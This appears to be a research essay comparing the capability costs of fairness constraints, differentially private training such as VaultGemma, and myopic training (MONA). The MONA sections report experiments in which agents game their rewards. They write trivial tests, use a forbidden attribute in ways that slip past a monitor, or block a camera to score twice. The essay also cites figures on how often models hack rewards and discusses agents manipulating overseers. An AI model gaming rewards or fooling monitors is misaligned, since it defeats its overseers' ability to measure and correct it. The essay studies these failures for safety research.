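These accuracy figures assume that the labels are correct. Suppose the lender in the example had wrongly recorded 9 good borrowers in group B as defaulters, all of them with a score of 0.4. On the corrected records, the unconstrained rule is 77.5% accurate and the equal-opportunity rule is 82% accurate, the reverse of the original figures.

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, produced this kind of reversal in an experiment. They treated the reoffending records in COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants in Florida, as the true labels, then corrupted some of them in a way that depended on the defendant's group. They trained classifiers on the corrupted labels with varying pressure to select both groups at equal rates. The fairer classifiers were less accurate when measured against the corrupted labels but more accurate when measured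 against the original ones.

The reversal depended on test data in which both groups had the same true rate of reoffending. Without that adjustment, fairness lowered accuracy until the label bias became severe. *How to be fair?* (2024) points out in a reply that the type of bias matters too, and that we should expect different results when the bias is in who ends up in the training data rather than in how they were labelled. Wick and colleagues also saw this with skewed training data, where two of their three fair methods overcorrected and became unfair to the other group.

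Biased measurements of people can have a similar effect even when every label is correct. Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, give an example with exam scores. In the advantaged group, unqualified candidates average 0 and qualified ones average 4. In the disadvantaged group the averages are 1 and 4, so the exam separates the candidates less well. Each set of scores has a standard deviation of 1, and half of each group is qualified. The most accurate cut-offs are 2 for the advantaged group and 2.5 for the disadvantaged one. They reject 2.3% and 6.7% of qualified candidates, respectively. Using 2 for both groups equalizes these rates but lowers accuracy in the disadvantaged group from 93.3% to 90.9%. If the exam had separated that group's candidates equally well, with averages of 0 and 4, the most accurate cut-off would have been 2, with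 97.7% accuracy.

Dutta and colleagues prove that such an ideal distribution always exists, but it may not describe any real candidates. An employer who has only the existing exam still makes more mistakes with the fair cut-off. The practical remedy is to collect better information about the disadvantaged group, which they show can reduce the trade-off.

Bad labels can distort the measurement of fairness as well. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) studied models that outline objects in pictures. On one dataset, raising label corruption from 50% to 75% reduced the measured gap between groups from 11.4% to 10.0%, although the gap measured against clean labels grew from 5.5% to 17.0%.

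### From fairness to safety constraints

Researchers should test a safety constraint at several strengths, because comparing only "on" and "off" can miss a compromise that sacrifices little capability. Cruz and Hardt give an example in which exact equality requires some random decisions, but a slack of 0.05 makes them unnecessary.

Equal baselines matter just as much for safety constraints, but unprocessing usually won't provide them. It works for fairness because moving the thresholds removes the constraint and keeps the model's scores useful. Researchers can't recover a long-horizon agent from one trained with a short horizon, so they have to train a second agent without that constraint.

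The counterpart of a biased label is a flawed reward, such as one that an agent can earn by writing easy tests. When a constraint lowers such a reward, supporters of the constraint can't assume that all the lost reward came from cheating. To check, they need a second measure that the agent cannot game, or a task where the researchers know the true reward.

The analogy is weakest in measuring safety. A lender can estimate true positive rates from the records of past borrowers, but the harm that a safety constraint is meant to prevent might appear only in much more capable systems, or only when a model detects that it isn't being tested. Researchers can still plot capability against the strength of the constraint, but they need a separate argument that a stronger constraint makes the system safer. The difference is partly one of degree, because fairness is also hard to measure. A lender never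 learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid, and studies of COMPAS used re-arrest within two years as a stand-in for reoffending, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains.

For the same reason, the success of postprocessing is weak evidence that developers could leave training alone and correct an AI system's behaviour afterwards. Postprocessing adjusts outputs to correct a measured gap, so it can't remove a harm that nobody can observe.

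Fairness studies also give little help in predicting how the frontier changes with model size. Once a classifier's scores are close to the best possible, the frontier depends on the population, and a larger model will hardly move it. Nobody knows of a similar limit for language models or agents, so the capability lost to a safety constraint at one model size doesn't by itself show how much would be lost at another.

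## What do differential-privacy studies teach about forecasting a cost before paying it?

Research on private training has gone further than research on fairness. Google researchers measured how a privacy constraint affected small language models, fitted a scaling law to the results, and used the method to plan a larger private model. They then trained that model and compared its loss with the prediction.

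The constraint is differential privacy. Let A be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's data. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set O of models it might produce,

P(A(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D′) ∈ O) + δ

Researchers call ε the privacy budget. With ε = 1, adding or removing one person's data makes any outcome at most 2.7 times as likely, apart from a tiny allowance δ. With ε = 8, the factor is about 3,000, a much weaker guarantee.

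### Clipping and noise

The standard method, DP-SGD, dates from 2016 and modifies ordinary gradient training. Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, set out its steps. The training program picks a random batch of about B examples and calculates a separate gradient for each one. It then clips the gradients, which means shrinking any that are longer than a limit C:

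clip(g) = g / max(1, ‖g‖/C)

If C is 1, a gradient of length 10 shrinks to length 1, and a gradient of length 0.5 stays as it is. After clipping, no single example can contribute more than C/B to the average. The program averages the clipped gradients and adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σC/B to each coordinate. It updates the weights with this noisy average and starts again with a new batch.

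A separate accounting program calculates ε from the noise multiplier σ, the number of steps, and the chance that a given example is in a batch (B/N, for a dataset of N examples). More noise lowers ε, and more steps raise it. Developers usually choose ε first and use the program to find the smallest σ that achieves it.

How much the noise hurts learning depends mainly on σ/B, the noise-batch ratio. Suppose σ is 0.6, C is 1 and the model has a billion weights. With a batch of 1,000, the noise in one step has a total length of about 19, while the average of the clipped gradients has a length of at most 1. With a batch of 500,000, the noise shrinks to about 0.04. Private training therefore needs very large batches. Total noise also grows with model size, because noise is added to every weight.

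### A scaling law for private training

In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained versions of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. The models had between 4.5 million and 778 million weights. The researchers trained the models at 18 noise-batch ratios, from 2^(−23) to 2^(−6), and also without noise. They tried three learning rates for the runs with noise and recorded the loss every 100 steps for up to 128,000 steps.

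They then smoothed the measurements and extended each training curve beyond 128,000 steps with the formula L = E + A/T^α, where T is the number of steps. They interpolated between the measured points to predict loss from model size, number of steps and noise-batch ratio.

To use the surface, a developer specifies a compute budget, a value of ε and the number of people who contribute data. A program lists the combinations of model size M, batch size B and steps T that use up the compute, according to

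compute = 6 · M · B · S · T

where S is the length of each text, 512 tokens in these experiments. For each combination, the accounting program finds the necessary noise, and the surface gives the predicted loss. The developer picks the combination with the lowest loss.

This approach needed far fewer experiments, because the researchers didn't have to train at every value of ε or every batch size. They always used batches of 1,024 and assumed a larger batch would affect training only by lowering the noise-batch ratio. Their own check showed this isn't quite right. At one fixed ratio, the smallest model ended with a loss of 3.59 when trained in batches of 128 and 4.06 in batches of 8,192, and they could not explain the difference. Batches of 2,048 and 8,192 gave similar results, so the error may be modest at the sizes that private training needs.

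They also tried to replace the surface with a formula. The first version, which gave each factor its own power law, was fairly accurate for runs with low loss but failed at high noise. Its exponent for the number of examples was an implausible 12.87, compared with 0.12 in a revised version that fitted better. A formula can evidently fit part of the data well even when its exponents mean very little, which makes it risky to extrapolate from.

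The surface shows that private training needs a very different recipe. With 10^22 operations, the best private model has about 10^8 weights, compared with about 10^10 for ordinary training. The usual rule is to train on 20 tokens per weight, but for ε between 1 and 10 the best ratio is typically between 1,000 and 100,000. As the privacy constraint is relaxed, the best recipe moves only very slowly toward the ordinary one. Even at ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful protection against someone trying to find out whether a person's data was in the training set, the best recipe is still closer to the one for ε = 1 than to the one for ordinary training.

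A poorly chosen training recipe makes private training appear to need far more compute than it does. McKenna and colleagues compared their recommendations with three fixed recipes, each using 10^19 operations. The recommended model matched the best of the three with a fifth of the compute. The recipe closest to ordinary practice, a 335-million-weight model with a batch of 1,295, needed more than 100 times as much compute as the recommended one.

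These figures count arithmetic operations, so they may understate the increase in training time. Bao and Bindschaedler report that a pass through the data takes 10 to 30 times as long with DP-SGD as with ordinary training, because DP-SGD computes a separate gradient for each example. McKenna and colleagues, however, say that well-parallelised software makes the overhead small, though they say that training across many machines needs more study.

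### When more compute stops helping

For a fixed ε and a fixed number of contributors, extra compute eventually brings almost no improvement. A developer can use it for larger batches, but each person's data then appears in more of them, so more noise is needed to keep ε fixed. Training for more steps also requires more noise. The table gives McKenna and colleagues' estimates of the points beyond which extra compute barely helps when ε = 1.

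| Contributors | Compute at saturation (operations) | Lowest loss | Weights in the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^5 | 1.3 × 10^16 | 7.28 | 4.6 million |
| 10^6 | 2.8 × 10^17 | 5.89 | 4.6 million |
| 10^7 | 3.8 × 10^19 | 3.73 | 17 million |
| 10^8 | 5.2 × 10^21 | 2.26 | 130 million |
| 10^9 | 8.5 × 10^22 | 1.36 | 330 million |

The exact points where the curve flattens are uncertain. For 10^8 contributors, the paper's main text puts the bend near 10^20 operations and the table gives 5.2 × 10^21, so the curve probably flattens gradually between the two. An ordinary model would also run short of fresh text eventually, but this analysis effectively assumes that each contributor can supply an endless amount, so the limit in the table comes from privacy.

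When the baseline's loss is below these limits, the compute multiplier is infinite, so it makes more sense to measure the reduction in capability in contributors or in ε. In these estimates, having ten times as many contributors lowers the loss about as much as multiplying ε by 16. For instance, the loss is 1.66 with either 10^7 contributors at ε = 64 or 10^8 at ε = 4.

A safety constraint could run into the same kind of limit. Step-by-step approval, for example, uses up overseers' judgement. If good judgement is scarce, extra compute may not make up for the shortage, and small experiments with plenty of good judgement would not reveal the problem. Anyone forecasting how much capability a constraint will sacrifice should therefore identify what it uses besides compute, and vary both in experiments.

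### VaultGemma as a test of the forecast

Later in 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights, the largest openly available one pretrained entirely with differential privacy. To plan it, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, kept the general method of McKenna and colleagues but tuned more carefully. For each combination of model size and noise, they trained at seven learning rates, fitted a parabola to the losses, and chose the rate at its lowest point. They also ran separate training runs of five different lengths instead of using losses from partway through one long run.

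The final model has ε = 2, and its guarantee covers sequences of 1,024 tokens rather than people. Training took 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences in each batch, or about 53 trillion tokens and 3 × 10^23 operations in total. Under the usual rule of 20 tokens per weight, the same compute would have trained a model with about 50 billion weights.

The final loss was within 1% of the prediction. The report gives only this margin, not the two losses. The result is impressive for such an unusual training run, but 1% of total loss can correspond to a large difference in compute. In the earlier example, the total loss is 2.00, of which 0.30 is reducible. A 1% error is 0.02, or 6.7% of the reducible loss, which at α = 0.05 corresponds to a factor of 3.6 in compute. A billion weights is also not far beyond the 778 million in the largest BERT model.

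Google predicted only the private model's loss. Forecasting how much privacy worsens the model also requires predicting the loss of a non-private baseline, and errors in the two predictions can add up.

### How far behind is VaultGemma?

Google compared VaultGemma's test scores with those of Gemma 3 1B (a newer model of about the same size) and the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The tests cover school science (the two ARC tests), common sense, reading and general knowledge.

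| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-C | 26.45 | 38.31 | 39.78 |
| ARC-E | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| PIQA | 68.00 | 77.37 | 70.51 |
| SocialIQA | 46.16 | 49.28 | – |
| BoolQ | 62.04 | 68.75 | 61.80 |
| TriviaQA | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

Sinha and McKenna (2025) call Gemma 3 1B the "non-private counterpart" in *VaultGemma*, a blog post with the same title as the report. They conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years ago. Google is more cautious on the model's information page, *vaultgemma 1b*, where it says the model may do worse than non-private models of similar size.

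"Five years behind" is reasonable as a slogan, but it is a poor measure of how far VaultGemma lags. GPT-2 averages about 3 points higher on the six tests they share and wins three of them, by up to 13 points. VaultGemma's clearest win is on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test. On ARC-C, VaultGemma barely does better than guessing among four answers. Oddly, GPT-2 beats even Gemma 3 on that test, so the scores may not come from identical test procedures.

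Gemma 3 1B also isn't a matched baseline. VaultGemma was trained on Gemma 2's data mixture, so some of the gap may come from better data and methods in Gemma 3. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) added Gemma 2 2B to the comparison in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. That model shares VaultGemma's data but has about twice as many weights, so it isn't an exact match either.

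Matching compute would probably make the gap look much larger. VaultGemma's training took 3 × 10^23 operations, about what OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-3, a model with 175 times as many weights. VaultGemma also used Gemma 2's data and much of its design, yet it roughly equals a model from 2019 despite years of progress in other parts of training. The five-year figure therefore describes where private models of this size stood in 2025. It doesn't mean that private training will catch up with today's models in five years, since that depends partly on how much data developers can collect.

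### A cost that loss can miss

The gaps between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 range from 3 points on SocialIQA, a test of social common sense, to 28.5 on TriviaQA. This pattern fits how the privacy guarantee works. Sinha and McKenna explain that VaultGemma essentially does not learn a fact that appears in only one training sequence. It can still learn facts that appear in many sequences. Losing rare facts is therefore partly the intended effect of the constraint, even when those facts are harmless and useful.

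Ramesh and colleagues tested whether private models leave out facts they failed to learn or make things up. They had models write encyclopedia articles, split the text into claims, and used another language model to check each claim against Wikipedia. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct on average, against 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although the Wikipedia articles were all written after its release. On AI topics, VaultGemma scored 43.2% and GPT-2 scored 27.7%.

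In a second experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion weights, on articles it had never seen. On the science articles, the private version with ε = 16 often had lower perplexity than the non-private one, but fewer of its claims were correct (53.6% against 56.1%). The difference in accuracy is small, but a researcher who measured only perplexity could have concluded that private training had improved the model.

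They also added invented facts to the training data of a small GPT-2. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times in each pass for the model to learn it, and at ε = 13 or below the model learned none of the facts. These thresholds don't carry over to large training runs. VaultGemma has an ε of 2 and still answers some trivia questions, presumably because its huge batches and dataset allow a far lower noise-batch ratio.

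Repetition weakens the protection as well. Google found no memorised text when it tested VaultGemma on a sample of about a million training sequences. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, instead tested passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. Given the first 50 tokens, VaultGemma reproduced the next 50 exactly in 7.6% of cases, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which treats each copy of a passage as a separate example. But on text like this, VaultGemma memorised only about 30% less than Gemma 2 2B, despite a large loss of capability.

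### How much of the cost is unavoidable?

Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, prove a limit for training that passes once through the data in M updates. Either the noise multiplier satisfies

σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M)

or an attacker who sees every noisy update can tell fairly reliably whether a particular example was in the data. Someone who guesses has a false-positive rate and a false-negative rate that add up to 1. If σ is below the threshold, the best attack brings the sum down to about 0.56 for 390 updates, and lower for more. The threshold itself falls very slowly, from 0.29 for 390 updates to 0.17 for 23 million.

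In their experiments, this amount of noise cut a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, from 82.2% to 43.4% after 25 passes through the data. However, they chose the optimiser settings for training without noise and then kept them fixed, and the batch size in this test was only 128. Bao and Bindschaedler list two carefully tuned private methods that reached 81.4% and 82.5% on the same pictures at ε = 8, a stricter guarantee than the threshold noise gives over many passes, where ε is well above 10. The networks differed, so tuning may not explain the whole gap, but private training can clearly do better than 43.4%.

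The theorem also sets a minimum for the noise multiplier σ, but learning depends mostly on σ/B, where B is the batch size. VaultGemma's σ of 0.61 is already well above the minimum of about 0.22 for one pass through its data. Its developers made that noise tolerable by averaging over batches of about half a million sequences. So the theorem rules out very low noise multipliers, but it doesn't set a minimum loss of capability.

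Better methods may reduce the capability loss further. One approach correlates the noise across training steps, so that some of it cancels out. *DP-λCGD* (2026) presents a version that needs hardly any more memory than DP-SGD, and Google has used correlated noise in its Gboard keyboard. But when Bao and Bindschaedler tried 11 recent methods on new datasets and networks, only 7 fully delivered the claimed gains. Private training adds randomness beyond that of ordinary training, so it is easy to mistake a single lucky run for progress.

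The loss of accuracy also depends on which training data the privacy constraint covers. Networks pretrained without privacy on a large public image dataset, then trained privately on CIFAR-10, have reached 95% to 97% accuracy at ε = 1. They lose far less accuracy than networks trained privately from scratch, but this approach leaves the first dataset unprotected.

Tuning is a particular problem for forecasts because developers often find a good learning rate on a small model and carry it over to a large one. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (Wang, Bu and Zhang, 2026) shows that μP, a standard set of rules for doing this, fails under private training. As layers get wider, the noise grows relative to the useful part of the gradient, so when the rules keep the total size of each update constant, the useful part shrinks. The paper proposes training the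 small model with extra noise, so that the ratio of noise to signal in each layer matches that of the large model. If the large model's layers are four times as wide, for example, the small one needs about twice the noise. With the ordinary rules, private training would seem to lose more capability as models grow, even if good tuning could have prevented some of that increase.

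## What has myopic training been found to cost?

Nobody has published a scaling law for the capability cost of myopic training or trained a large model to check a forecast of it, as was done with VaultGemma. Most of the evidence comes from three small experiments on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), in which Farquhar and colleagues compared agents trained with and without the method. In all three, the MONA agents earned less of the reward measured in training but behaved more as the researchers wanted.

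### How MONA changes the objective

Purely myopic training counts only the immediate reward, so the agent has no reason to do preparatory work, such as writing tests, unless the work pays off at once. MONA therefore adds an approval reward. In state s, it favours the action a that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval, given before anyone sees the outcome.

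The change to the training program is small. After the agent has attempted a task, the program splits the record into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward, and runs the usual update as if each step were a whole task. This takes almost no extra compute, and most of the added resources go into producing the approval.

Suppose a coding agent earns 0.1 for writing valid tests, whether they are easy or thorough. Its program then earns 1 for passing all the easy tests or 0.7 for passing 70% of the thorough ones. Ordinary training uses the total reward, which is 1.1 with easy tests and 0.8 with thorough ones, so it reinforces writing easy tests. MONA uses only the immediate reward for the tests, which is 0.1 either way, so it reinforces neither choice over the other. It would favour thorough tests only if the overseer could recognise them.

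Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from each thing to whatever it affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward used in training. In ordinary training, these chains run through every later state to every later reward. In MONA, they stop at the immediate state and its two rewards, so the agent gains nothing by influencing later states or rewards.

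A myopically trained agent can still gain by making the present action look better to the overseer than it is. The theorem also describes only what training encourages. An agent might take the first step of a hack because that step happens to look good, or it might have picked up goals of its own that lead it to plan ahead.

### Three experiments

#### Writing tests and programs

In the coding experiment, agents built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solved short Python problems in two steps. Each agent first wrote ten tests, which a fixed copy of the same model scored for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The agent then wrote a program and earned a reward for the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the program could also reinforce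 the choice of tests.

Farquhar and colleagues ran each method with ten random seeds. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agents typically wrote one trivial test ten times. On a problem that asked for a sorted list, one of these agents tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its program returned the input unchanged. Skipping the sort saved eight characters, which reduced the length penalty by 0.016. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. The ordinary agents ended with higher measured reward, but the MONA agents did better on reliable held-out tests.

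The starting point was artificial, though. Gemini 1.5 Flash was already good at such problems, so the researchers left room for improvement by telling it to act as a bad programmer and write incorrect solutions. Without that instruction, MONA taught the already competent model nothing new. Its benefit was that it avoided teaching the hack, which ordinary training still did.

MONA also allowed a simpler form of cheating. In some cases the agent wrote a program that just listed the expected answer to each test. This takes only one step, so a shorter horizon doesn't prevent it. The length penalty removed the incentive to do it here.

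#### Deciding on loans

The second experiment used the same model to accept or reject invented loan applications. The agent first summarised an application, then made its decision from the summary alone. It was supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised summaries that referred to it. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision 100% of the time, while the legitimate evidence, whether income exceeded expenses, predicted it 70% of the time.

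A decision that matched the data earned 1, and any other decision earned −1. An agent using only the legitimate evidence could therefore average at most

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

while an agent using nationality could average 1. Over five seeds, the MONA agents reached roughly 0.4. The ordinary agents scored higher because they learned to use nationality in ways that the monitor missed. When the researchers changed the nationality on an application and left everything else alone, the ordinary agents' reward fell sharply and the MONA agents' reward hardly moved.

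MONA appears to lose up to 0.6 on the measured reward, or 30 percentage points of accuracy. All of that loss comes from obeying the rule to ignore nationality. A compute multiplier would be infinite here, because an agent that obeys the rule cannot score above 0.4 with any amount of extra training.

#### Blocking a camera

The third experiment used a toy world, a 4×4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent is supposed to push one box into the hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 point per box, so it can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. The researchers' true reward gives 1 point for the first box and subtracts 1 for the second.

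The paper shows the results as graphs. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) read the final rates from the data Google DeepMind released. The rewards in the table are calculated from those rates. The calculation ignores a small penalty for each move and assumes every hacking agent pushed in both boxes.

| | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked the camera and scored twice | 91.5% | 0.0% |
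| Pushed in one box as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% |
| Failed | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Average observed reward | 1.91 | 1.00 |
| Average true reward | 0.08 | 1.00 |

These figures come from the original training runs, so they aren't an independent replication. The conditions were also ideal for MONA, because the researchers calculated the approval from the true reward. Real overseers will be noisier, and an overseer that is a trained model may be much less useful.

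MONA could also remove a hack that an agent had already learned. When Farquhar and colleagues applied MONA to an agent that always blocked the camera, the agent learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an untrained one.

#### An experiment that didn't work

The team built another environment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to collude, with each letting the other win some auctions for a penny. The agents tried various forms of collusion but never settled on one. They ended up bidding as high as their limits allowed, just as they did under MONA, so MONA neither reduced performance nor prevented any lasting collusion.

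Farquhar and colleagues blame the learning setup and report the auctions only in an appendix. The result is still a useful reminder of how they chose the other three environments. In their blog post, they say they "jumped through a lot of hoops" to make reward hacking happen and to make it easy to see. The experiments show that MONA can prevent a hack that ordinary training finds, but not how often ordinary training would find one.

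### The sign of the cost

In these experiments, whether MONA has a cost or a benefit depends on which reward the researcher counts. Write the observed reward as the true reward plus H, the extra reward an agent gets by hacking. Then

observed cost = true cost + (H of the ordinary agent − H of the MONA agent)

In the grid, the ordinary agent scores 1.91 and the MONA agent scores 1.00, so the observed cost is 0.91. H is 1.83 for the ordinary agent and 0 for the MONA agent, so the true cost is 0.91 − 1.83, or −0.92. MONA lowers the score by about one box but raises the true reward by about as much.

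A developer would usually see only the first of these numbers. Farquhar and colleagues could calculate the second because they had designed the true reward. On an open-ended task such as running a business, a developer may have no better measure of success than the training reward. MONA would then look like a plain loss of capability even if it were preventing serious reward hacking.

The experiments also can't settle the opposite worry, that an agent loses something by never learning an excellent strategy its overseer would fail to understand. None of the three contains such a strategy, and in each, the strategy the overseer would miss is a hack.

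### Why MONA would miss Move 37

Two of Farquhar and colleagues' proofs help to explain why MONA would find a move like Move 37 difficult, if not impossible, to learn. If the approval for each action equals the reward that a perfect agent would go on to collect, the MONA agent is itself perfect and the constraint costs nothing. If the approval instead equals what some expert would go on to collect, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. For the reward in question,

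expert ≤ MONA agent ≤ best possible agent

so the loss can't exceed the gap between the expert and the best possible agent.

Suppose the expert's usual play from some position is worth 6 points. One unusual move is worth 7 if the expert's usual play follows it, so a MONA agent will learn that move and beat the expert. Another is worth 10 if several more unusual moves follow it, but only 4 if the expert's usual play does, so the agent will learn to avoid it. Move 37 was presumably more like the second move.

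A MONA agent could still be superhuman in other ways. It might work much faster than people, or think of a new strategy and explain to the overseer why it would work. But letting the agent argue for its own actions also gives it a chance to mislead the overseer within a single step.

In Go, losing such moves would be a pure loss, because the reward is exactly right: the agent wins or it doesn't. In a task with a flawed reward, a strategy that nobody understands may score well because it is brilliant or because it exploits the flaw. Suppose a fraction p of these strategies are good and gain g each, while the rest do harm h. Giving them all up changes the average outcome by

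(1 − p)·h − p·g

If g and h are equal, this is an improvement whenever fewer than half the strategies are good. If the harm is nine times the gain, that threshold rises to 90%. Nobody has estimated p for a real system.

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because the harm an AI agent could do was still fairly limited. They recommended better monitoring first, except when a developer cannot tolerate even rare disguised failures and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them.

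Part of the reasoning behind that advice soon became dated. In the comments on their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues wrote that there wasn't much serious reward hacking. MIRI, a research institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, reports in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) that signs of it increased in early and mid-2025. In one test in the report, a model hacked its reward 80% of the time, and 95% of the time when the prompt asked it to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended. Such figures don't separate multi-step hacks from single-step ones, and MONA only helps with multi-step hacks.

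### Ngo's objections

The most thorough case against this kind of training is Richard Ngo's essay *Arguments against myopic training* (2020). Ngo argued that it would make agents much harder to train and had no clear safety benefit. Rohin Shah, who later became the senior author of the MONA paper, defended myopic training in the comments.

#### The overseer has to predict everything

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the overseer only has to recognise a good outcome, and the training process identifies which actions led to it. In myopic training, the overseer has to judge each action before its outcome is known. If an agent sends an email, an ordinary overseer can wait for the reply and base the reward on it, but a myopic overseer has to decide immediately whether the email was a good idea. Ngo thought that having to understand the value of each move would have delayed AlphaGo by years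 or decades.

Shah accepted that this is a significant handicap when people can specify the right reward. But he argued that someone has to predict an action's long-term effects, since nobody can wait a century to score it, and that leaving the prediction to the agent means trusting its idea of what is good. He also hoped for overseers more capable than the agents they train, such as a person assisted by several AI systems. An agent could then be better than any human while its overseer could still follow everything it did.

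Ngo suggested a possible compromise: the overseer watches the whole task, then approves or disapproves each action separately. He thought this would recover some of the lost capability but make manipulation easier. Farquhar and colleagues later tested something similar in the loan experiment. They let outcomes influence the approval for a summary by basing it on the decision a frozen model made after reading it, and the agents went back to using nationality, which MONA was meant to prevent.

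#### Approval can be rewritten as reward

Ngo also showed that any approval function M can be turned into an ordinary reward:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ·max M(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Suppose the approval for an action is 8, the best approval available at the next step is 10, and γ is 0.9. The converted reward is 8 − 0.9 × 10 = −1. An ordinary agent that looks ahead then values the action at −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, which is the original approval. Both forms of training favour the same behaviour, and both may reward an agent for thinking about the distant future, so an agent trained myopically can still be a long-term planner.

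Shah agreed with that last point, but thought the benefit of step-by-step approval came when the feedback was slightly wrong. A small error in a reward can make a disastrous plan score best, because the agent will search for ways to exploit the error. A similar error in step-by-step approval is less likely to lead to such a plan, since a person would have to approve of each action along the way. Shah also saw little reason to convert approval into reward, because the agent would then have to work out again which actions deserved credit.

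The MONA experiments are consistent with Ngo's equation. They gave both agents the same unconverted rewards and showed that the horizon then makes a large difference. This comparison is probably more practical, because a developer starts with a particular flawed reward and has to choose how far ahead to optimise it.

#### A good enough overseer can be manipulated

Ngo's strongest argument is that myopic training may have to sacrifice either safety or capability. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book. If the prediction is detailed enough, it will contain the propaganda, which may influence the overseer to approve the paragraph that leads to it. Ngo doubted that a vaguer prediction would be good enough to train a capable agent. The overseer of a rocket project,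 for example, would have to foresee months in advance which nuts and bolts the rocket will need.

Evan Hubinger replied that an agent could learn to imitate what a very capable overseer would do, so nobody would have to judge the consequences of the agent's actions. Ngo didn't expect imitation to keep up with other methods. Shah thought people often judge actions by habit and rules of thumb, without predicting their consequences in detail. He agreed that this would be harder with an agent more intelligent than its overseer.

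The experiments support Shah on one point. Ngo expected agents to rarely tamper with their training by accident, because the training code is hard to access. The ordinary agents in the coding experiment never touched the training code, but they found by trial and error that they could weaken the tests used to score them. A shorter horizon stopped this. However, the overseer in that experiment only had to check whether simple tests were correct. Ngo's objection concerns tasks where even an expert can't tell which actions will lead to good results, and no MONA experiment includes such a task.

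### What nobody has measured

As of late 2026, no published work appears to have tested MONA on a larger language model or a real task. Heath's new experiments used a learned overseer but ran mostly in the same small grid. The two language-model experiments each had only two steps and used a model that was already modest when the paper came out. Nobody has compared MONA with a matched baseline across different amounts of reinforcement-learning compute, so there is no estimate of its compute multiplier yet.

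The MONA experiments also don't measure how many hours of expert oversight a difficult task would need. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, accurate rewards for individual steps require expert knowledge and careful annotation. The experiments avoided most of this work by using a language model to check tests and summaries, or by calculating the approval exactly.

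The survey also describes a less drastic way to change how later rewards count. Models that learn from step-by-step scores often hack them, and a main cause is that training adds up the scores of all later steps. Using the lowest later score instead greatly reduces the problem, because an agent can no longer make up for one terrible step with high scores on the others. For example, a solution with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 has a higher sum than one with three scores of 0.5 (1.9 versus 1.5), but a lower minimum (0.1 versus 0.5). This method still counts later rewards, so it lacks MONA's guarantee about incentives, but a study of how much capability MONA gives up should include it as an alternative that gives up less.

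A reader of the blog post asked Farquhar and colleagues for tests on tasks they hadn't selected for reward hacking. They replied that they wanted to see such tests too. They had tried more realistic settings at the start of the project but struggled to get multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models at all, even without MONA. They expected this to have become easier since, but the core team had moved on to other work.

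## How would the cost of myopia change on longer tasks?

MONA's language-model experiments had two steps per task, but an agent that writes software or runs a business may take hundreds. In theory, a purely myopic agent can lose nearly all the achievable reward on a long task. With approval rewards, the loss depends mostly on how accurately the overseer judges each step, and that accuracy may fall as tasks get longer.

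### Myopia without approval

Suppose a designer cares about future rewards with a discount of γ* = 0.99 but trains the agent with a smaller discount γ. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and R, the agent loses at most

(γ* − γ) / ((1 − γ*)(1 − γ)) · R

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) derives this from two geometric series. A reward of R at every step adds up to R/(1 − γ*) under the true discount and R/(1 − γ) under the shorter one, and the bound is the difference. With R = 1, the most an agent could earn is 100.

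| Training discount (γ) | Approximate horizon in steps | Largest possible loss, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 80 |
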